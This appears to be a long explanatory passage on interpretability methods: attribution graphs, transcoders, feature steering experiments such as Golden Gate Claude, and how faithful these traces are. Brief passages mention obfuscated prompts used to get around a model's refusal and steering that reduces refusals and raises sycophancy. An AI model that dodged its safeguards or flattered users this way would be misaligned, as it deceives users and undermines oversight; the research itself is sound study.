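Both wrong answers are still in the nineties, which supports the claim that size and last digit have separate paths. The experiment doesn't explain how the model arrives at a particular wrong digit. If the model picked at random among the nine wrong digits each time, at least one of the two predictions would still come true about 21% of the time. One success out of two is therefore weak evidence that the model adds the remaining digit to itself.

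Lindsey and colleagues ran a better test of the lookup step, using text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The lookup table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in an academic citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicted the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and 1959 + 36 again adds a 9 and a 6 in the last digits. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The new last digit could be predicted in advance, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

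The model uses the feature in more than one kind of text. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a starting time that ended in 6. Researchers do not yet know how the model recognises that such texts call for addition. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix, which offers another possible way to describe the calculation.

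### Comparing a graph with a known mechanism

For most prompts, no one knows the true mechanism, so a graph can't be checked against it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses a task whose mechanism earlier researchers had partly worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the smallest version of GPT-2 should continue with a number above 11. Those researchers had found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of years before it.

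The interpretability company trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features. It traced this prompt and selected the features with the strongest direct effects on the ten most likely answers. It then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts to see which answers each feature promoted.

Of the many relevant features, the one that contributed most to the answer "18" was typically active just before the later dates in a text, even when one was in Roman numerals. But it promoted numbers above 60 most strongly, largely regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Other features had an effect only for a narrow range of starting years, such as 6 to 14 for one feature and only 11 for another. These look more like entries in a table than a general comparison of two numbers.

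Some influential features had no obvious connection to the task. One promoted even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it was active before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons". Another feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

Goodfire suggests that selecting features from many prompts might have removed some of these distractions. The study also didn't change any features in the model, so it can't show which of them GPT-2 relies on. It does show that a graph can point researchers to the right kind of feature without their starting from a hypothesis. However, the results were less tidy than those from neurons, and the narrow features may partly reflect how the transcoder divides up the task.

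### What selected cases can and can't establish

A successful test shows that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt, which is why Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs". They also describe the cases as a biased sample, because they chose prompts on which the method had revealed something interesting. They estimate that the graphs were satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases therefore don't show how common any of these mechanisms is, and a common mechanism could be missing because the transcoder captures it poorly.

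Replications test whether the results depend on one company's models and software. In their joint review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey and colleagues report that several groups rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs were generally sensible but incomplete, and in many cases error nodes hid the important steps. The small models in these studies also tended to have simpler mechanisms than Claude. Even many successful replications would not correct for the original selection of prompts, because a group that repeats the Dallas case starts with a prompt already known to work.

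When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the main chain was similar but not identical across the three languages. Of the 27 features in the groups that the languages appeared to share, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports more serious instability with other methods, which don't use transcoders. The circuits they found changed substantially when the researchers drew a new sample of inputs or changed the settings.

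Another limitation is that the interventions had to be strong. To make Claude give a synonym of "small" instead of an opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their activation on a prompt that actually asked for a synonym. The answer began to change at about four times that activation. The swap in Gemma 2 2B needed a factor of ten. Ameisen and colleagues often found that setting features to zero wasn't enough to change the answer, so they used negative values.

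The researchers suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, as with the "say _A" group in the acronym graph, which contains only one feature. But very high activations could push the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and its response would then reveal little about how it normally works.

Two checks in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* help separate these explanations. The earlier comparison with random features shows that a strong intervention isn't enough by itself. Switching off the planning features also made "an" less likely without using extreme values, since most features are inactive on most texts.

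## Steering experiments: what happens to the output when one feature is turned up

In most of the traced cases, researchers changed whole groups of features. Steering is a simpler experiment in which researchers set a single feature by hand and check whether its topic appears in the output. This tests the last step, from a feature to the words it should promote.

### How to turn up a feature

Researchers steer in two main ways. Clamping sets the feature's activation to a fixed value, whatever the prompt. Addition leaves the natural activation alone and adds a multiple of the write direction on top. Clamping makes this change:

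change to the residual stream = (chosen activation − natural activation) × write direction

The invented colour feature had an activation of 2 and the write direction (0, 0.5, 1), so clamping it to 10 adds 8 times that direction, or (0, 4, 8). On a prompt where the feature is inactive, clamping it to 10 adds 10 times the direction.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) clamped features of a sparse autoencoder. They split the residual stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, then changed one feature's activation in the reconstruction and left the error unchanged. They did this at every token position and ran the later layers as usual.

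The output depends heavily on how strongly the feature is activated. Templeton and colleagues measured this strength in multiples of the feature's highest activation on their training data, and usually tried values from −10 to 10. Interesting changes typically required values outside the feature's natural range. At around 100 times the maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The researchers suspect that a single feature needs so much strength because related features are normally active alongside it.

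Later studies choose the strength by a rule. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, had models answer ten instructions at 14 strengths. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

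Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0, so an answer that only repeats the concept scores 0. For each concept, they used half of the instructions to pick the best strength and reported the score on the other half. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted the strength until the next-token probabilities had shifted by a set amount, which makes different features easier to compare.

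### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In the best-known steering experiment, published in May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained an autoencoder with about 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

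Anthropic let the public use a steered version of Claude for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 on the Golden Gate Bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge. In a piece also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison reports that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate", in honour of the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables".

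A feature for errors in computer code gave subtler results. At 3 times its maximum activation, the model reported an error in code that had none. At −5 times the maximum, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output that the correct code would have produced. This is hard to explain if the feature only promotes words about errors, since the model also had to work out what the code was meant to do.

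*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bridge label fits the feature only at very high activations. The median text that activates the feature is unrelated to the bridge, by Anthropic's own ratings. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that weak activations are less specific, but point out that the strongest ones affect the output most. Even so, setting the feature to ten times its maximum activation gives only weak evidence of what it does at a tenth of that maximum, which may be all that an ordinary prompt produces.

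### Features that respond to a topic without promoting it

The triggers and effects of the bridge feature matched, but for many features they don't. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its write direction favours most, then calculated two scores:

- **Input score:** the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on the list.
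- **Output score:** the rise in the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list when the feature is turned up after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". The probability counts for less if the token's rank is low.

If steering moves a listed token from almost nothing to first place with a probability of 80%, the output score is about 0.8.

They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few features scored high on both. Liu and Deng had found that many features near the start of Gemma 2 align with output tokens. The low early output scores suggest that this alignment mostly reflects the model's shared table of token vectors, since turning up such features rarely produces the tokens.

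One feature, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consisted of forms of "hair". When this feature was turned up, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl whose "hair was a mess". Another feature, in layer 8, responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. At high strength, it made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

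The "primary" feature did affect the output, but by promoting what tends to follow its trigger, not the trigger itself. At medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher, which Arad and colleagues counted as no effect. One sentence could be a coincidence, but a low output score doesn't rule out an influence on what the model writes about. An input feature at the start of a chain should behave this way, because its effect depends on later features.

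Steering worked better when it used only features with an output score of at least 0.9. The steered texts then contained an average of 1.1 to 1.4 listed tokens, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 without the filter. Random subsets of the same size showed no improvement. However, the output score and this measure of success both count tokens from the same list, so they agree partly because of how they are defined.

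Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether descriptions of features predict the effects of steering. They wrote one description from the texts that activate a feature most, one from the words its write direction promotes, and one from the words whose logits change most when the feature is turned up. A language model then read a description and three sets of steered texts, and had to pick the set that came from the described feature. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

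One test of a feature's description is whether it can be used to pick out the text a model writes when that feature is turned up. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on the feature's triggers passed this test 49% of the time, and two kinds of description based on its outputs passed 57% and 55% of the time. Trigger-based descriptions were better at predicting which texts activate a feature. Combining the approaches worked best on both tests, but even the best combinations picked the right steered texts only about two-thirds of the time.

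The text that activates a feature and the words the feature promotes can also complement each other. One feature is active on text about business competition and promotes the word "war", as in "trade war" or "bidding war". When the researchers compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand, 41 pairs were similar, 13 had no clear relation, and in the rest the output description was broader or added a different aspect. They examined only features whose descriptions had passed both tests, so mismatches may be more common among features in general.

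More recent work also suggests that features should not be chosen by their activity alone. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are often not the best at producing it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the statistical coefficients used to select features with the effects of very gentle steering. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects, and had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

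### Comparisons with prompting and trained methods

If a model uses features to choose a subject, we might expect turning one up to work at least as well as cruder methods. Wu and colleagues tested this on 500 concepts. The simplest alternative was a prompt telling the model to include the concept. Another method, difference in means, takes the model's average internal activity on text about the concept, subtracts its average on ordinary text, and adds the result as a steering direction. They also tested LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, and their own ReFT-r1, which learns one direction from labelled examples.

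The table gives overall scores, out of 2, for two layers of Gemma 2 9B. The last two rows come from Arad and colleagues, who repeated the test.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference in means | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Autoencoder features, original test | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Autoencoder features, repeated test | 0.29 | 0.39 |
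| The same, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Autoencoder features did badly in the original test. Selecting them by how well they detected the concept raised the average detection score across both models from 0.70 to 0.92 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but slightly lowered the average steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from selecting features by output score. But when they repeated the original test, their scores were higher even before filtering, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the automatic judge is inconsistent. Filtering raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered result. It also removes the concepts that steer badly, whereas the other methods were tested on all 500.

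Trigger-based labels can work if researchers choose them carefully. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to user-assigned tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept only the 50 best matches and tuned the strength for each feature. Several sets of these features scored close to LoRA, though below prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. This fits with the other findings if a label is a good guide to a feature's effects only when it has strong evidence behind it, which a typical label lacks. The features also came from a middle and a late layer and stood for common topics, which may be easier to steer towards.

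By 2026, some steering methods outperformed prompting, but they did not work by turning up single features. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained an intervention to imitate the changes that a prompt causes inside the model. The intervention beat prompting on two parts of AxBench because its answers included the concept more reliably, although on the smaller model they were noticeably less relevant. The ranking of methods also depends on how much loss of fluency and relevance a benchmark allows. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) set a minimum rating for both. When that minimum rose above 1.2 out of 2, scores fell sharply, especially for the methods with the strongest effects.

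These comparisons measure how useful steering is, not whether features are real causes of the output. A prompt can change thousands of features at once, in combinations the model encountered in training, while steering changes one. A feature can therefore give a weak result when steered alone and still play a small part in a chain of features that works well.

### Side effects

Strong steering often damages the text. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage". In AxBench, answers for every method became less relevant to the instruction as the steering strength increased. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) found a sharp drop in fluency when stronger steering directions were added to the model's internal activity.

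This happens partly because turning up a feature also amplifies its small effects on unrelated words. Suppose a feature's write direction slightly overlaps with the vector for an unrelated word, so that the feature's natural activation raises that word's logit by 0.1. This multiplies the word's odds by about 1.1, which is hardly noticeable. At ten times the activation, the logit rises by 1 and the odds are multiplied by about 2.7. The stronger activation affects thousands of other words in the same way, and it also pushes later features over thresholds that the natural activation would not have reached.

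Steering can also change behaviours it wasn't aimed at. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that this happened often among the 67 behaviours they studied in three models. In many cases, steering towards one behaviour changed a second, but steering towards the second didn't change the first. This would be expected if the first behaviour's write direction matches the read directions behind the second, because the second's write direction need not match the read directions behind the first. The researchers could largely predict the side effects from the unsteered model. Their steering directions were learned for particular behaviours, so steering with a single autoencoder feature may have different effects.

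*SteeringSafety* (2025) found that social behaviour and moral or political judgement shifted most, whichever behaviour the researchers steered, while reasoning changed little. Making models refuse less, for example, worsened their results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Steering can still damage reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports the effect of turning up each of three supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 38% to 14%, 20% and 33%. The questions have four options, so 14% is worse than guessing and suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. A drop like this reveals little about what a feature represents. Output about a specific topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, is better evidence because general damage to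 the model wouldn't produce it.

### From what a feature can do to what it did

Steering can show that a feature is able to change the subject of a text. To claim that input words changed the output through that feature, we also need evidence that it had this effect on a particular prompt, at its natural activation there. For example, turning a "school bus" feature up to ten times its maximum activation might make the model describe any character as a bus driver. But if the feature is inactive after "He likes yellow. He works as a", it can't explain the model's answer to that prompt.

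Removing a feature that is active at its natural strength is a better test than turning it up. Templeton and colleagues did this with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They set each active feature to zero, one feature at one position at a time, and measured how much the logit of "Sacramento" changed relative to that of "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

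Activation alone would not have identified the Lakers and California features, which were only the 70th and 97th most active on the prompt. Across this prompt and one about emotions, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of removing it was just 0.12. The correlation was 0.81 for attribution, which estimates a feature's effect from the model's gradients.

The effects also depended on the question. When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, removing the California and Los Angeles features had little effect on the answer "Boston". Steering with those features would probably have made the model mention California in response to both questions. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method found no interesting intermediate steps.

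Steering can come closer to the natural case if the feature is set to a realistic strength. A researcher could record the school-bus feature's activation on the yellow prompt, then set the feature to that value on the control prompt, "He works as a". If "school bus driver" becomes about as likely as it was after the yellow prompt, the natural activation is enough to produce the effect. If the answer changes only at ten times that value, something else in the yellow prompt must be contributing.

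Removal has its own weakness, which is that a small effect doesn't prove a feature was idle. In the "painter" example, removing the colour feature also silenced an opposing feature, which made up for most of the loss. A backup feature can do the same by switching on. Suppose feature A adds 2 to the logit of "bus" and also keeps a later feature, B, inactive by subtracting 3 from its sum:

| | With A | Without A |
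|---|---|---|
| A's contribution to "bus" | 2 | 0 |
| B's sum (threshold 1.5) | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 |
| B's activation | 0 | 4 |
| B's contribution, at 0.4 per unit | 0 | 1.6 |
| Total for "bus" | 2 | 1.6 |

Removing A lowers the logit by only 0.4, although A supplied all of the original 2. Opposing units hide a feature's contribution in the same way, and Ahmad and colleagues' results favour them over backups like B.

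A small effect can also have simpler causes. Other features may promote the same topic, or the answer may be so probable that a real drop in its logit barely changes its probability. Measuring the logit directly avoids the second problem.

To check for compensation, researchers can remove A while holding the later features at their original values. In the example, B then stays inactive and the logit falls by the full 2. This check can't replace the ordinary removal test, because it also blocks any help A might give the answer through later features. If removing A matters only when B is held inactive, then A contributed to the answer, but the model would have given much the same answer without it.

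## Measurements of how much the traced chains explain

Removing one feature shows what it contributed to one answer. Researchers also measure coverage and faithfulness to judge the method as a whole. Coverage is the share of the model's computation that features account for; error terms make up the rest. Faithfulness is how well the features predict what the original model does when something changes.

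### How closely features reproduce the model

The strictest test of coverage is how often the replacement model, run without error terms, chooses the same next token as the original. For the 18-layer model, the best result was about 50%. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on short passages drawn at random from a public text collection, keeping only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with a probability below 80%. This filter removed the easiest tokens, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

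The test is also strict, because errors build up from layer to layer. Measuring reconstruction error avoids this buildup, because the transcoder reads the original model's activity at every layer. On the usual scale, 0% is a perfect copy and 100% is about as bad as always predicting the average output. The error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with 88 active features per token, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 235. Most of the case studies are about Haiku, so they rely on the less accurate copy.

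In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) matched the original model more closely by using transcoders to imitate less of it. They compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained to reason at length before answering. Their transcoders imitated only the difference between the two models' MLP layers, and the first model's own MLP layers stayed in place. The combined model's top choice differed from the reasoning model's on 9.2% of tokens with an average of 10 active features, and on 13.6% with an average of 0.1. Without the transcoders, it differed on 28.5%.

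These figures aren't comparable with the 50% above, because they include many easy tokens. Even the original Qwen model agreed with the reasoning model on about 61% of tokens. But the study shows that a small set of features can account for a specific behaviour. Hu and colleagues linked about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total, to words of hesitation such as "wait". When they removed these features from the combined model, its answers became less than half as long, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

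### Completeness and replacement scores

Two further scores measure how much of an attribution graph depends on error nodes. Both use the influence values described earlier, which count all paths from a node to the output:

completeness score = share of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and features rather than error nodes, with more influential nodes counting for more

replacement score = share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes

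Suppose a token activates feature A, A activates feature B, and B raises a logit. A, B and the logit each receive 80% of their input from the previous node in the chain and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because it counts only paths that lead all the way back to the token. Adding another feature with the same split would leave completeness at 0.80 but lower replacement to 0.41.

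Ameisen and colleagues scored a graph of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37.

Longer paths could explain most of this gap. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path had 2.3 edges in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. Raising 0.80 to the power of 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power of 3.7 gives 0.40. Both are close to the actual replacement scores, even though the path lengths come from a different prompt. A cross-layer transcoder can also shorten paths by skipping steps that the model really takes, which can raise its replacement score while making it less faithful to the model.

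Pruning lowers the scores further, because the removed nodes then count as error. The effect on one acronym prompt was:

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 55 nodes therefore still accounts for 70% of the inputs that matter. However, the diagrams in the case studies show only selected parts of such graphs. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they often leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that detect that a prompt is a maths problem. We therefore don't know how much the diagrams account for, but it must be less than the pruned graphs do.

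Earlier work with sparse autoencoders suggests how large this drop can be. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the smaller circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted for verb agreement scored only 0.21, where 1 would normally mean matching the full model.

A closer match to the model's output doesn't necessarily make a graph more complete. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues describe extra training that brought the predictions of a GPT-2 replacement model closer to those of the original model. The difference between the two sets of probabilities fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

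### Whether the original model responds as predicted

Coverage scores come from the graph itself, so they can't show whether the original model uses the same mechanism. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues again switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts, but this time they measured the changes in later features rather than in the output. They then compared these changes with the influence that the graphs assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs ranked all the effects correctly by size and 0 that their ranking was no guide to the real one.

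This is a good result for choosing which features to test. But the comparison ignores whether a feature strengthened or weakened the later one, and constrained patching guarantees some of the agreement.

In another test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These numbers are consistent, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

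The differences grew in later layers. The direction of the effect drifted gradually, while its size could become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed normalisation causes the errors in size. In the original model, a large change also increases the number the vector is divided by, which limits the change, but the local replacement model keeps that number constant.

Transcoders with more features reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately, but they predicted the direction of changes slightly less accurately and the size clearly less accurately. Transcoders are trained to reproduce outputs, so making them larger won't necessarily make the graphs more faithful.

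These results can be reconciled with the successful interventions in the case studies, because those interventions usually changed whole groups of features and checked only whether the expected features or words became weaker or stronger. A graph can correctly predict that suppressing "Dallas" will weaken "say Austin" but be wrong about how much. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

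Other methods have similar problems. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* examines transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, which makes their circuits easier to read. It reproduces the main results of the original study of these models, but presents evidence that the circuits don't match how the models compute their answers.

### Three reasons why traces fail

The scores are averages, and results on individual prompts vary widely. Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate, from their own judgement, that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. Even on those prompts, they say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the estimate shouldn't be read as the share of the model's behaviour that the graphs explain.

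Failures can also be hard to interpret. The graphs for roughly half of the poems contain no features for a planned word, which could mean either that the model didn't plan or that the transcoder lacked the feature.

**Error nodes.** An error node has no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and random capitals, for a program that searches for passwords. The graph contained features related to refusal, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what in the request caused the refusal. The transcoder was trained on more typical text and probably copied the model poorly on this request. This is a serious weakness for safety research, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write in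 unusual ways.

The twelve "during" prompts don't all share a single "say during" feature. This is an example of feature splitting, in which a transcoder divides one concept among several narrower features. In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. For example, a general feature for US cities might then respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles.

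Feature splitting makes it hard to compare prompts. If two graphs contain different "say during" features, the model may be using two mechanisms, or the transcoder may have split one mechanism across several features. Features became more specific as Ameisen and colleagues made their transcoders larger. Smaller transcoders would reduce the problem, but they would leave more of the computation to error nodes.

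**Some labels are too coarse.** One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. The short label works for that prompt, but someone who relied on it would wrongly expect the feature to be active on any mention of the state. The label for the verb-list features in the software licence example is also too broad, because it fits many texts that don't activate them as well as those that do. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a test with 20 new prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs and 20 that didn't. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of the 20 prompts with lists and in none of the others.

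Labels are less reliable when a feature is only moderately active. Hu and colleagues had a language model label each feature from sample texts, then use the label to recognise other texts that activate it. Random guessing would score 0.50. The labels scored 0.82 to 0.84 on the texts that activated a feature most strongly, but only 0.69 to 0.73 on texts drawn evenly from all those that activated it. In an attribution graph, a feature's activation depends on the prompt and may be far below its maximum.

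### Features from models that have learned nothing

A feature with an accurate label may still reveal little about what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used each description to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated that feature.

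The random models' features often scored about as well as the trained models', especially in the larger models. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random embedding for every occurrence of a token, so no token had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the test can detect meaningless features.

One explanation is that the structure comes from the text. Most sentences don't contain a word like "river", and even a random network produces a distinctive pattern when the word appears. An autoencoder can turn this pattern into a "river" feature that is easy to describe, although the network has learned nothing about rivers.

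Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained models from random ones. Entropy measures how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. It is 0 bits for a feature that responds only to "river" and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four different words. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as features became less tied to single words, but stayed low in random models. A middle step in a chain, such as a "Texas" feature that is active on a prompt that never mentions Texas, is therefore better evidence of learned computation than a feature for the word "Dallas".

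*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, also compared features from trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The trained model's features were much better at sparse probing, which checks whether a few features can detect a property of a text, but they were only slightly easier to describe. The random model's features did better on a test of whether switching off the features for one concept leaves other concepts intact.

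In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder. Their three baselines tied either the features' directions or their patterns of activity to random values. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.69 for sparse probing, compared with 0.72. On causal editing, which changes features to alter what the model does, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

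The causal editing result matters most here because it means a successful intervention doesn't prove that training has found the units the model uses. All three studies tested sparse autoencoders rather than transcoders, and none traced chains. Correctly predicting effects several steps away, as a graph can, is a harder test than any in these studies. Still, a transcoder with some parts randomised would be a useful comparison for tracing studies.

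### A record of one run

Even a complete and faithful graph would describe only one prompt. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did in a single run. Suppose a program calculates one price on weekdays and another at weekends. A trace of a Tuesday run would show the weekday calculation but not that a weekend one exists.

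Studying many prompts can reveal structure that a single graph doesn't show. Earlier work found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix, which suggests that they add using a kind of trigonometry. Graphs of addition instead contain lookup table features for particular combinations of digits. According to the joint review, transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape. Separate features can then reproduce the answer to each sum without showing the pattern that connects them.

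Another approach is to look for connections in the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. The difficulty is interference, which produces strong weights between features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the very largest positive weights, many linked features that were never active at the same time. They therefore tried correcting each weight by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

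corrected weight = weight × average of (source activation × target activation) ÷ average target activation

Suppose the weight between a source feature and a target feature is 0.5, and the target has an activation of 2 on one token in ten and 0 on the rest. If the source has an activation of 4 on those same tokens, the average product of the two activations is 0.8 and the average target activation is 0.2. The corrected weight is 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 2. If two features have a weight of 5 but are never active together, their corrected weight is 0.

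After this correction, many more of a feature's strongest connections made sense. But some extremely small weights also became large, so the ranking depends heavily on which features tend to appear together, not only on how the model connects them.

The approach worked best on addition, a narrow subject. When Ameisen and colleagues considered only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts, they could interpret most of the connections between them. These connections formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59, with features for the two numbers leading to lookup table features and then to features for the sum. For most other subjects, they found the connections hard to understand.

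### Graphs as a source of hypotheses

Researchers who use attribution graphs reply that an incomplete graph can still be useful. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues argue that mechanisms inside models are often too surprising to guess in advance, so researchers need a way to explore a model without a theory and can then test what they find with more targeted experiments. For example, a partial graph is enough to suggest that a model chooses a rhyme before it starts a line, and an intervention can then confirm or refute this.

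The numbers mostly support this argument when the claim is that a mechanism exists. A rank correlation of 0.72 is high enough to identify features worth testing, and errors in an effect's estimated size matter less if an experiment will measure it anyway. Success on a quarter of prompts is also acceptable for exploration, though it makes the method slow. If grouping the features of each graph takes one to two hours, one useful finding takes four to eight hours of work, or less if researchers give up on poor graphs early.

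The argument doesn't apply to claims that a mechanism is absent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains some harmful mechanism, and that tracing would reveal it a quarter of the time. If researchers look and find nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7% (0.075 ÷ 0.975). The real detection rate is unknown, but Lindsey and colleagues also warn, in their study of Claude, that failing to find a problem using their methods would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

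It is also unclear whether graphs produce better hypotheses than methods that take less work, such as trying many prompts and reading the outputs. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) made one comparison of this kind with image generators, using annotators who didn't know which images the researchers had altered. Features chosen from a graph were better at changing an object's usual colour than the single feature being traced. They also destroyed the object less often than the same number of features chosen for being active together. For language models, the joint review proposes measuring how long researchers take with each tool to get from an unexplained behaviour to a correct, tested explanation.

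## What a chain of active features leaves out: attention and suppressed features

Better transcoders could shrink the error nodes in an attribution graph, but even a perfect transcoder would leave two gaps that come from how researchers build the graphs. The graphs hold attention fixed, so they don't show why the model took information from one earlier word rather than another. They also include only active features, so they can't show that a word changed the output by keeping a feature inactive.

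### Why the model attended to "Sally"

One test prompt mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". In the attribution graph, an edge runs from the "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to the "Sally" logit. The edge is correct, but the graph doesn't show why the model copied this word rather than any other earlier word. Ameisen and colleagues admit that older methods could explain such copying in very small transformers, so the graphs are a step backwards in this respect.

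The model answers "B" when asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph shows that the "B" in the answer came from the "B" in the prompt, but not how the model chose among the three letters.

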